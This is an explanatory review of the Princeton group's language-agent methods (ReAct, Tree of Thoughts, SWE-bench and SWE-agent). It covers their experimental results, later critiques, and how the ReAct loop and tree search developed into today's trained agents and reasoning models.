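# Princeton's language agent research: ReAct, Tree of Thoughts and SWE-agent

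## The Princeton group and the ReAct loop of thought and action

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and users direct it through a prompt, the text it is given to continue. A prompt can contain instructions and a few worked examples. Including examples is called few-shot prompting, and it does not change the model itself. Chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions in an environment, such as a search engine or a computer's command line, and sees their results.

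Between 2022 and 2024, a group around Karthik Narasimhan at Princeton University published three methods for turning language models into agents: ReAct, Tree of Thoughts and SWE-agent. Narasimhan describes himself as an associate professor on sabbatical and head of research at Sierra, an AI company. Shunyu Yao, first author of ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, went to OpenAI and then to Tencent, the Chinese internet company. A Tencent executive introduced him as the researcher who proposed ReAct in an interview published by Sinica Podcast, and Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* still listed him as chief AI scientist in November 2026. Another AI researcher named Shunyu Yao, a former physicist who worked at Anthropic, is at Google DeepMind. John Yang, who created SWE-agent with Carlos Jimenez and others, took his master's degree under Narasimhan and is now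 a doctoral student at Stanford.

A few months before ReAct, the group built a test environment for agents. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a shopping site with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 written requests. For each request, an agent had to find and buy a suitable product. The group's best system, which learned from recorded human purchases and from trial and error, succeeded on about 29% of requests, compared with almost 60% for expert humans.

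### How ReAct works

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from a standard description of an agent. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set A of permitted actions. It chooses by a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that gives the probability of each action given the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains all observations and actions so far. Choosing the right action may take considerable reasoning, and a policy that outputs only actions has nowhere to do it.

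Formally, ReAct only expands the agent's set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action in L is called a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, giving cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where âₜ is the thought, so every later choice depends on it.

Since L has no limits, an agent could hardly learn from scratch which thoughts are worth writing. Yao and colleagues therefore relied on a large model's existing command of language. They put one to six hand-written trajectories in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model, and left the model itself unchanged. A trajectory is the full record of thoughts, actions and observations on one task. Writing one took no special skill, since annotators just typed their own thoughts above the actions they took.

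How often thoughts occur depends on the task. In question answering, a thought comes before every action. In a household game, which may take more than 50 actions, the examples contain only occasional thoughts, at points such as the completion of a subgoal. The model's output determines where new thoughts occur.

To answer questions, the model had three commands for using Wikipedia. Suppose it is asked which of two magazines started first. (This run is an illustration, but the dates and some of the thoughts follow examples that Yao and colleagues quote.) The model first writes a thought that it needs to search for both magazines and compare their dates. It then writes search[first magazine], and the software returns the first five sentences of the article, which include the year 1844. The model notes the year in its next thought and searches for the second magazine. The five sentences returned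 contain no date, so the model notes this and writes lookup[started]. This command works like a browser's find function and returns the next sentence on the page containing that word, which gives the year 1989. In its last thought, the model compares the years, 1844 < 1989, and then ends the run with finish[first magazine].

Using chain of thought alone, the model would have to recall both years from its training, while using actions alone, it would have to go from a page of search results to an answer without writing down the comparison. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the commands weak, even though better retrieval software existed, because they wanted the model to use reasoning to find information.

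### What the experiments found

Google has since retired PaLM, so the PaLM results are now of historical interest, but ReAct's reputation is based on them. HotpotQA questions require information from two or more Wikipedia passages, and FEVER asks whether claims are supported, refuted or lacking evidence.

| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
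| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then majority vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best trained systems of the time | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct did slightly worse than chain of thought on HotpotQA and better on FEVER, where a true and a false claim may differ by one small detail that can be checked on Wikipedia. A majority vote over 21 chains of thought beat ReAct by six points on HotpotQA and roughly tied with it on FEVER. Two combinations of ReAct and the majority vote did best. In one, ReAct ran first, and the vote took over if ReAct had not answered within seven steps (five on FEVER). In the other, the vote came first, and ReAct took over if fewer than half of the samples agreed on an answer. Both combinations needed only three to five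 samples to match the accuracy of the vote alone with 21.

To examine why ReAct trailed chain of thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 200 trajectories, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones from each method. Among the right answers, 14% of chain of thought's rested on invented facts or reasoning, against 6% of ReAct's. Invention accounted for 56% of chain of thought's wrong answers and none of ReAct's. The 56% cannot be compared directly with the 6%, because one is a share of wrong answers and the other a share of right ones. Weighting each share by how often the method was right or wrong gives a fairer overall comparison, with invention in an estimated 44% of all chain-of-thought answers and 2% of ReAct's. The samples are small, and the researchers who devised ReAct did the labelling.

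Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought. In one type of error found only in ReAct, the model kept repeating the same thought and action and never got out of the loop. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. In another 23% of failures, a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering. In the remaining 29%, the answer was right but did not match the official label exactly.

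A further experiment on HotpotQA anticipated how developers build agents today. On the smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, few-shot ReAct was the worst of four methods, because the models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) these models on 3,000 trajectories that the 540-billion-parameter model had generated and that ended in correct answers. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four methods. The tuned 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the largest. They argue that training on answers or chains of thought mostly makes a model memorise facts, some of them false, while training on trajectories teaches it to look facts up.

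The larger gains came on long tasks. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with goals such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories for each of six types of task and combined them in pairs to make six prompts. On 134 unseen games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, the average one 57% and the worst 48%. With the same examples but no thoughts, the best of the six prompts reached 45%, less than the worst ReAct prompt. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, reached 37%. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that a fine-tuned GPT-2 had done much better than BUTLER, but they left it out of the comparison because it had trained on all types of task at once. They also tried thoughts that only restated the surroundings and what remained to do, and these prompts succeeded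 at most 53% of the time.

On WebShop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product for 40.0% of 500 requests, against 30.1% for actions alone and 59.6% for expert humans. Its average score rose much less, from 62.3 to 66.6 out of 100. The score gives partial credit:

r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price fits) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

Here r_type lowers the score for products of the wrong kind. If a buyer wants waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under $90, and the model buys the right shoe at the right price but in red, the purchase scores 3/4 and counts as a failure. A large gain in successes with a small gain in score suggests that thoughts mostly turned nearly correct purchases into fully correct ones. That fits the examples Yao and colleagues give, in which the model wrote out which options matched the request before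 buying.

### Thoughts or matching examples?

Both examples in an ALFWorld prompt always came from the same type of task as the current game, so a model that had to heat something saw two solved heating tasks. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked whether ReAct's gains came from the thoughts or from the matching examples. Their longer journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added more models, a prompt without thoughts, and WebShop.

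They kept the game the same and changed the examples. In one variant, they combined all the thoughts into one at the start. In another, they replaced each thought with a placebo, such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". They also swapped 36 names of objects and places in the examples for synonyms, and took one or both examples from a different type of task. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, over 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the other two.

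| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One example of another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
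| Both examples of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The bottom row shows that every model's performance collapses when neither example matches the task, although the types of task share up to 80% of their actions. Some of the collapse may occur because the examples don't show the necessary commands. For heating tasks, the substitute examples showed objects being put somewhere, which presumably never demonstrates the command for heating, so a model could plan well and still not know what the simulator accepts. But missing commands don't explain the result of another of their tests. Putting two objects in a place takes the same commands as putting one there, yet GPT-3.5 Instruct still fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed one object and the task asked for two.

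The evidence on whether thoughts help is more mixed than Bhambri and colleagues suggest. Two models did better without thoughts, GPT-4 by 43 points, and two did worse. Placebo thoughts did not harm GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, but they lowered GPT-3.5 Instruct's score by about ten points and Claude 3 Opus's by nearly half. With 60 games, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. GPT-4's gain is much larger than that margin, and it shows that the benefit Yao and colleagues measured on PaLM does not reliably carry over to later models.

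Evidence is mixed on whether the content of a thought steers what the model does next. *ReAct*, a post on Google's research blog (Yao and Cao, 2022), describes a household task that the model failed after a false thought. The model completed the task after a person rewrote two thoughts, but this is a single case. In contrast, Bhambri and colleagues found that 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took immediately after a thought were invalid, as were about 80% of those GPT-3.5 Turbo took.

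The WebShop replication is less informative. Every model scored between 1% and 8% under every prompt, far below the original 40%. Bhambri and colleagues, who lacked the original requests and drew new ones at random, read the drop as another sign that ReAct needs matching examples. They may be right, but the scores are too low to distinguish one prompt from another. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o scored zero under all prompts because it added explanations to its actions that the simulator could not read. Bhambri and colleagues held it to the same strict format as the other models, so the test measured format compliance as well as planning.

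The critique undermines the hope that a few-shot prompt with two examples containing thoughts would teach a model to plan in general. Every variant in the table, including the one without thoughts, still has the model act, read the result and act again, so the experiments do not test whether that loop is needed. Gathering the thoughts at the start also works only because nothing in ALFWorld changes by itself, as the critics acknowledge. Writing a thought between actions performs poorly as a prompting technique for several models from 2023 and 2024, but the experiments do not test it in models that learn it through training.

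Most of today's agents run on models of that second sort, and worked examples have largely disappeared from their prompts. The ReAct prompt that *DeReAct* (2026) uses as its baseline on two current benchmarks consists of instructions and a format: one thought and one action per response, with no planning several steps ahead. The typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still has search, lookup and finish, but it describes them without giving examples. The skill now comes from training. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classifies ReAct under prompting, a 2024 system called AutoAct under training on synthetic trajectories, and 2025 systems such as ToolRL and Search-R1 under reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The critics' worry could still apply in another form, since a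 trained agent might do well only on tasks that resemble its training tasks. The critics' results do not settle that question.

### How the loop became a default

ReAct spread quickly among programmers. In March 2023, Willison (2023), in *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*, shared a description of LangChain, a software library that let developers connect tools to a model using the ReAct pattern. A tenfold cut in the price of ChatGPT had just made repeated calls to the model affordable. Yao, in his *Research Statement*, calls ReAct the most widespread method for language agents and the basis of AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent. Yao is assessing his own work, but later work by others supports his assessment.

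By 2025 developers were training models to use the loop, including for deep research agents, which search the web at length and write reports. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) finds that most such agents trained by reinforcement learning adopt ReAct and treat the whole interaction history as the agent's state. It also reports that accuracy rises if an agent can continue after an invalid tool call instead of having its run ended. In the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the developers of one such agent say they deliberately chose plain ReAct over more elaborate designs. They cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods able to use more computing power eventually outperform intricate human designs.

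OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses the same loop, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software sends the model a prompt that includes a schema for each tool, giving its name, purpose and parameters. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the model's reasoning, the call and the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. These three items are ReAct's thought, action and observation, except that the reasoning now comes as a readable summary and an encrypted body. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each of which lengthens the prompt, so Codex has to compress the history before it exceeds the model's input limit. Yao and colleagues had faced a milder form of this problem when long examples threatened to exceed PaLM's limit.

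Surveys of source code differ on how common ReAct is, mostly because they define it differently. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) counts seven of 13 coding agents with a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure, and several others that use something similar within a larger workflow. *Harness Engineering* (2026) finds a variation of ReAct in all 11 systems it examines, nine of which use a plain cycle of action and observation. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares Codex, an agent called OpenCode and a much smaller research prototype, and finds that each runs a while loop in which the model picks the next tool. The Princeton group's mini-SWE-agent also works this way. The four agents in *Harness Engineering* that come from model providers now all add a planning mode, which draws up a plan before the ReAct loop carries it out.

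## Tree of Thoughts: searching over lines of reasoning

A ReAct agent follows a single line of thought and action, and a model that writes one chain of thought also follows a single line. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. If an early step is bad, the model has no procedure for comparing it with alternatives or going back. A majority vote over many chains doesn't solve this, because each chain still depends on its own first step. Voting also works only when chains reach identical answers, which rarely happens with prose.

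*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 work on several partial solutions at once. The model suggests and evaluates next steps, while ordinary software tracks the alternatives and selects which to pursue. The underlying idea dates to the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as search through a tree, where each node is a partial solution and each branch is a step that changes it. The solver uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which branch to try. Programmers wrote the heuristics of the chess computer Deep Blue by hand, and the Go program AlphaGo learned its own in training. Yao and colleagues instead asked the language model how promising a partial solution looked.

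### Four choices and two search procedures

In Tree of Thoughts, a thought is one intermediate step towards a solution, a narrower meaning than in ReAct. A state s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ] consists of the problem x and the thoughts so far. To apply the method to a new kind of problem, a developer first decides how big a thought should be. A thought has to be small enough that the model can produce varied candidates and big enough that it can judge whether a candidate helps solve the problem.

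The developer then chooses how to generate candidates. Sampling them separately suits long thoughts such as paragraphs, which differ anyway. Asking for a list in one response suits short thoughts, because separate samples would often repeat each other. To evaluate states, the model can either rate each one by itself or compare them all and vote for the best, which is easier when quality is hard to put into a number. The last choice is the search procedure. Yao and colleagues made these choices differently for their three tasks:

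| | Game of 24 | Mini crosswords | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | One equation | One word filled in | A short plan |
| Candidates | Listed together | Listed together | Sampled separately |
| Evaluation | Rating | Rating | Vote |
| Search | Breadth-first, five states kept | Depth-first, at most 100 steps | Breadth-first, one state kept |

Breadth-first search goes level by level:

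1. Start with the bare problem as the only state.
2. From every state still in play, generate k candidate thoughts and add each to a copy of that state.
3. Evaluate all the new states and keep the b best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of levels, then write the answer from the best state left.

Depth-first search follows one line as far as it will go:

1. From the current state, generate candidates and sort them, most promising first.
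2. Evaluate the first one. If its value exceeds a threshold, move to it and start again from step 1. Otherwise discard it, with everything that could follow from it, and try the next.
3. On reaching a complete solution, record it.
4. When a state has no candidates left, return to its parent and continue there.

### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each once, to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A model that begins with "4 + 9" can no longer make 24, because no combination of the remaining 10, 13 and 13 works. About 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought failed in this way at the first equation.

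With the tree, the model first proposes a list of possible equations, which might include 13 − 9 = 4, 4 + 9 = 13 and 9 × 13 = 117 (some of these are illustrations). In response to a second prompt, the model rates whether the remaining numbers can reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The first equation leaves 4, 4 and 10, which should be rated "sure" because a quick trial finds a solution. The second leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't reach 24 but might still be rated "maybe" because the numbers are about the right size. The third should be rated "impossible" because it leaves numbers that are plainly too big.

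The software has the model rate each state three times, turns the ratings into a score and keeps the five best states. The model then proposes a second equation from each. From 4, 4 and 10, it can write 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24 at the third level. In a final call, the model combines the three equations into one expression. Because the software keeps five states each round, one wrong rating doesn't necessarily make the search fail.

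Yao and colleagues tested this in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard games. The results belong to the GPT-4 of that time.

| Method (GPT-4, May 2023) | Games solved (%) | Reported cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.3 | |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 | |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0 | |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33 | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49 | $0.47 |
| Tree, keeping one state | 45 | |
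| Tree, keeping five states | 74 | $0.74 |

The "best of 100" rows count a game as solved if any of the 100 attempts was right. This standard is fair for this game because anyone can check an equation immediately, and it makes the gap much smaller than the often-quoted 4% versus 74%.

The reported costs are less certain. The tree generated 5,500 tokens per game and the 100 chains generated 6,700, yet the tree reportedly cost more. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, the tree's reported token counts come to about $0.37, half the reported cost. The same calculation for the chains matches their reported cost. However, when Wang, Jain and colleagues reran the experiment for *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), they paid about $1.60 per game for a 76% success rate. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the search at about 70 states per game, with four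 model calls for each.

Wang and colleagues also compared methods at equal budgets. With GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts consistently did much better than majority voting over reasoning chains, which stopped improving early. Majority voting did better with the weaker GPT-3.5.

### Crosswords, writing and ordinary benchmarks

On 20 five-by-five crosswords, with ten attempts at each, chain of thought got an average of 15.6% of words right and solved 1% of the puzzles. Tree of Thoughts got 60% of words right and solved four of the 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got only 20% of words right. Its weak point was the model's judgement of partial solutions. GPT-4 sometimes ruled out a correct word because it was rare. For instance, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a typing error. When Yao and colleagues stopped discarding partial solutions that the model judged impossible, results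 got worse overall, but the search came across solutions to three puzzles it had otherwise missed.

The writing task asked for four paragraphs, each ending in one of four given, unrelated sentences. Some of the researchers compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree's passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times, with 38 ties. A simpler method, in which GPT-4 repeatedly revised a first draft, did about as well as the tree. A GPT-4 grader gave it 7.67 out of 10, against 7.56 for the tree.

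Gains on ordinary benchmarks were small. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge. With only 100 questions in each test, these differences may be due to chance. GPT-4 was already good at these tasks, and Yao and colleagues recommend the method only where chain of thought struggles.

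### Does success come from proposing or from judging?

The model both proposes thoughts and judges them, and which job limits the result matters for cost and further progress. Yao and colleagues split the jobs between two models. With GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 judging, they solved 64% of games. With the roles reversed, they solved 31%, which suggests that proposing is the harder part. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern, scoring 72% with a GPT-3.5 judge at about a fifth of the cost of a GPT-4 judge. But when they replaced the judge with random choice, performance collapsed.

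Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, examined this more systematically. They replaced one half of the system with a simulated component whose accuracy they could set, and varied the size of the model doing the other half. As the simulated judge became more accurate, larger proposers pulled further ahead of smaller ones on the Game of 24. With a simulated proposer, models of 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters were almost equally good judges. They then ran the full method with real models in both roles:

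| Games of 24 solved (%) | Llama-3 8B proposes | Llama-3 70B proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Chain of thought | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Tree, 2B judge | 0.2 | 10.8 |
| Tree, 8B judge | 1.3 | 33.4 |
| Tree, 70B judge | 1.9 | 33.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the proposer matters more than the judge, and recommend using a large model to propose and a small one to judge. The table supports this only when the judge is competent enough. With the 2-billion-parameter judge, the large proposer did no better than with chain of thought, and replacing that judge with the 8-billion model tripled the proposer's score.

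The result may not extend far beyond puzzles like this one, where judging takes only a little arithmetic. In 2024, Ziru Chen and others concluded that tree search needs a judge that is right at least 90% of the time, though they tested only one proposer. Few models of that period were that accurate on other tasks. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check finished answers, it recognised 16% of the wrong ones on GSM8K and 3% on HotpotQA.

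*Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (La Rosa, Hulse and Liu, 2024) tested the method on SWE-bench, the Princeton group's test of whether a system can fix real problems reported in software projects. Four open models each wrote five plans and voted for the best, then wrote five code changes based on it and scored them. None fixed a single issue, in 150 attempts for Llama-3 70B and 100 for each of the others, and they did no better without the tree. The tree raised the share of Llama-3's changes that the test software accepted for testing from 1% to 10%. The models were given the project's name and the text of the issue but none of the project's files. GPT-4 also scored zero on the test without access to files, so the result is weak evidence about tree search itself.

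### Search moves inside the model

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a similar model. DeepSeek rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, only for correct final answers and the right format. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model could compare alternatives and go back within one long chain of thought, without the outside software that Tree of Thoughts had needed, a process DeepSeek calls in-context search.

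DeepSeek had also tried explicit search, which it lists among its failures. It used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, which Yao and colleagues had left for future work. The model split its answers into marked steps, and a separate value model estimated how promising each step was. DeepSeek trained both models on the answers the search found, then repeated the process. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and when DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value model to judge small steps, so repeating the process did not steadily improve the model.

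DeepSeek adds that its failures do not rule out such approaches, and that search can still help a finished model when paired with a good value model. Its experiment also had a different aim from Tree of Thoughts, which leaves the model unchanged and searches only while answering.

Models trained to reason now do better on the original puzzle than GPT-4o does with a tree. In *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o solved 14% of games with chain of thought and 62% with a tree. With a plain prompt, o1 solved 73% and the smaller o1-mini 77%. On Blocksworld, which asks for a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, GPT-4o scored only 12.4% with the tree and 41.5% with a majority vote over five chains, while o1 scored 99.2%. On a test of logical deduction, the tree cut GPT-4o's score from 91.8% to 32.8%, which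 the researchers attribute to the model checking its own steps poorly. They did not equalise computing costs. A hundred games with the tree cost about $60, and they note that reasoning models can cost up to 60 times as much to run as ordinary ones.

DeepSeek's comparison does take token use into account. On competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a majority vote over 16 of its answers barely helped, although it used more tokens in total than R1. But these are two different models, and majority voting uses computing power less effectively than tree search.

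Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, ran a more controlled experiment, using equal compute and very small models trained from scratch. One model learned to backtrack from written records of a depth-first search, including its dead ends, and searched within a single long chain of reasoning. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts. Separate attempts did better on CountDown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies, but the single chain did better on hard Sudoku, which needs a much deeper search. After further training by reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of CountDown problems, while the search it had learned from solved only 57%, so it had found a better way to search. This favours the view that models can learn through training to do the search themselves, at least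 in puzzles whose answers software can check, though the experiment didn't test a tree search run by outside software.

Search can still improve on what a trained model does alone. A majority vote raised R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%, and DeepSeek expects tree search to complement long reasoning in the same way. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) describes a tree search that explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing as its token budget runs down. On mathematics problems with fixed budgets, it beat other tree searches and strong repeated-sampling methods. It used a separate reward model to rate answers, whereas Tree of Thoughts used the language model itself.

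Whether a tree helps seems to depend on the quality of that guidance. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) reports that a tree without guidance made OSS-20B, a reasoning model, perform worse because the search spread its budget over dead ends. The tree improved performance when the search used estimates of each step's value and a rule that accounted for the remaining budget. Mahila and Maurya (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, found a different weakness in one of two tree searches they tested on small Llama models. It merged similar branches so aggressively that it ran out of paths to explore, so a larger budget could not help.

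None of these experiments compares tree search with long trained reasoning in the same large model using equal compute, so how much explicit search still adds is uncertain. Its role in training is also unsettled. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that search has worked well for producing training data but that few researchers have built it into reinforcement learning itself. The systems that do so branch only at tokens where the model is uncertain, which reduces the explosion of possibilities that DeepSeek encountered. One of them, TreePO, reuses computation shared by its branches, cutting the compute needed to generate text by up to 43%.

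## SWE-bench and SWE-agent: an interface built for a model that writes code

Software can immediately check an answer to the Game of 24, and it can also check solutions to many programming tasks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used this to turn real software repairs into a benchmark. Many programmers keep their projects on GitHub, a website where users report bugs or request features in "issues". Someone with a fix submits it as a "pull request", often with new tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result.

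### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept a pull request only if the fix made at least one failing test pass. After they dropped cases where the software wouldn't install or run, 2,294 tasks remained.

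For each task, a system receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. The codebases average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The system returns a patch, which is a list of changes to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it. The patch has to make the failing tests pass, and a median of 51 further tests check that everything else still works. The resolve rate is the share of tasks for which all these tests pass. The programmers' fixes changed only 33 lines on average, so a large part of the work is finding which lines to change.

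Codebases of that size did not fit in the prompts of 2023 models, so Jimenez and colleagues used a standard search program to pick files that shared words with the issue and put those in the prompt. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In almost half of the tasks, a prompt with room for 27,000 tokens of code contained none of the files that needed changing. Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens brought in more of the right files, but Claude 2's rate fell to 1.22%. Given exactly the right files, it resolved 4.8%, and 5.9% when the researchers also cut those files down to the lines around the fix. Irrelevant code evidently lowered the models' performance, and the group designed its next system with this in mind.

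### A new kind of computer user

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) let the model look for the code itself. They argue that language models are a new category of computer user, with their own needs and abilities. People can skim past a screen of irrelevant output, but a model has to process all of it, which costs money and can lower its performance. Scrolling with the arrow keys, though easy for a person, is wasteful for a model that must write out every key press. Programmers have long had editors designed around human strengths and weaknesses, and Yang and colleagues wanted an equivalent for models. They call it an agent-computer interface, meaning the commands a model may use on a computer and the form in which results come back.

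They left the model unchanged and adjusted the interface to it. They read through GPT-4 Turbo's runs on a few practice tasks, looked for what went wrong and changed the commands accordingly. At each step, the model writes a thought and a command, as in ReAct. Suppose that an algebra library treats an equation with unequal powers as if all its powers were equal. (The file and the edit come from an example that Yang and colleagues give, and the other steps follow the usual course of a run.)

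1. The model writes a short script that reproduces the bug, and runs it.
2. It searches the project for a name mentioned in the issue. The software lists the files that contain the name, with the number of matches in each. If there are more than 50 results, it shows none and suggests a narrower search.
3. The model opens the file solvers/diophantine.py. A viewer shows at most 100 of its 3,093 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a line.
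4. With one edit command, the model replaces lines 404 to 407 with new text that checks whether all the powers are the same.
5. A linter, a program that looks for faulty code, checks the edit. If the edit has introduced a syntax error or an undefined name, the software undoes it and shows the model the error, the rejected version and the original. Otherwise the viewer shows the updated lines.
6. The model runs its script again and, if the bug is gone, submits the patch.

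SWE-agent shortens all but the last five observations to one line each. This removes outdated pages of code from the model's context but keeps its earlier thoughts and actions.

When Yang and colleagues left the rejected version of the code out of the error message, the model was more likely to repeat the same edit, and when they left out the original, it sometimes worked from an outdated copy. A drawback of the syntax check is that a model can't remove an argument from a function by starting with the line that defines it, because the remaining uses would then count as undefined names.

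From this work they drew four design principles:

- Commands should be simple, with few options and short documentation.
- Important operations, such as editing, should take as few commands as possible.
- Feedback should be informative but concise.
- Guardrails, such as the syntax check, should stop errors from spreading and help the model recover.

### What the interface added in 2024

Much stronger models have since surpassed these results, but the results are still the main evidence for the group's claim. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained. The shell is the Linux command line, and a demonstration is a worked example of a successful run.

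| System | Full test (%) | Lite (%) | Cost per solved Lite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31 | 2.67 | $0.13 |
| Retrieved files, Claude 3 Opus | 3.79 | 4.33 | $0.25 |
| Shell without demonstration, GPT-4 Turbo | | 7.33 | $0.79 |
| Shell with demonstration, GPT-4 Turbo | | 11.00 | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47 | 18.00 | $1.67 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | 10.46 | 13.00 | $2.18 |

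The previous best score on the full test, 3.8%, came from Claude 3 Opus with retrieved files. SWE-agent raised that model's score to 10.5% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 1.3% to 12.5%. On Lite, letting GPT-4 Turbo act in a plain shell and see the results added 8.3 points, and the special interface added another 7.0. Yang and colleagues credit the interface with 10.7 points, but they compare SWE-agent, which had a demonstration, with a shell agent that had none. Without a demonstration for either system, the gain is 9.0 points. Weak grading tests explain little of the result, since GPT-4 Turbo's Lite score falls only from 18.0% to 17.3% with the extra tests in *UTBoost* (2025).

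Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent (GPT-4 Turbo) | Lite (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Edit command without syntax check | 15.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| All observations kept in full | 15.0 |
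| No demonstration | 16.3 |

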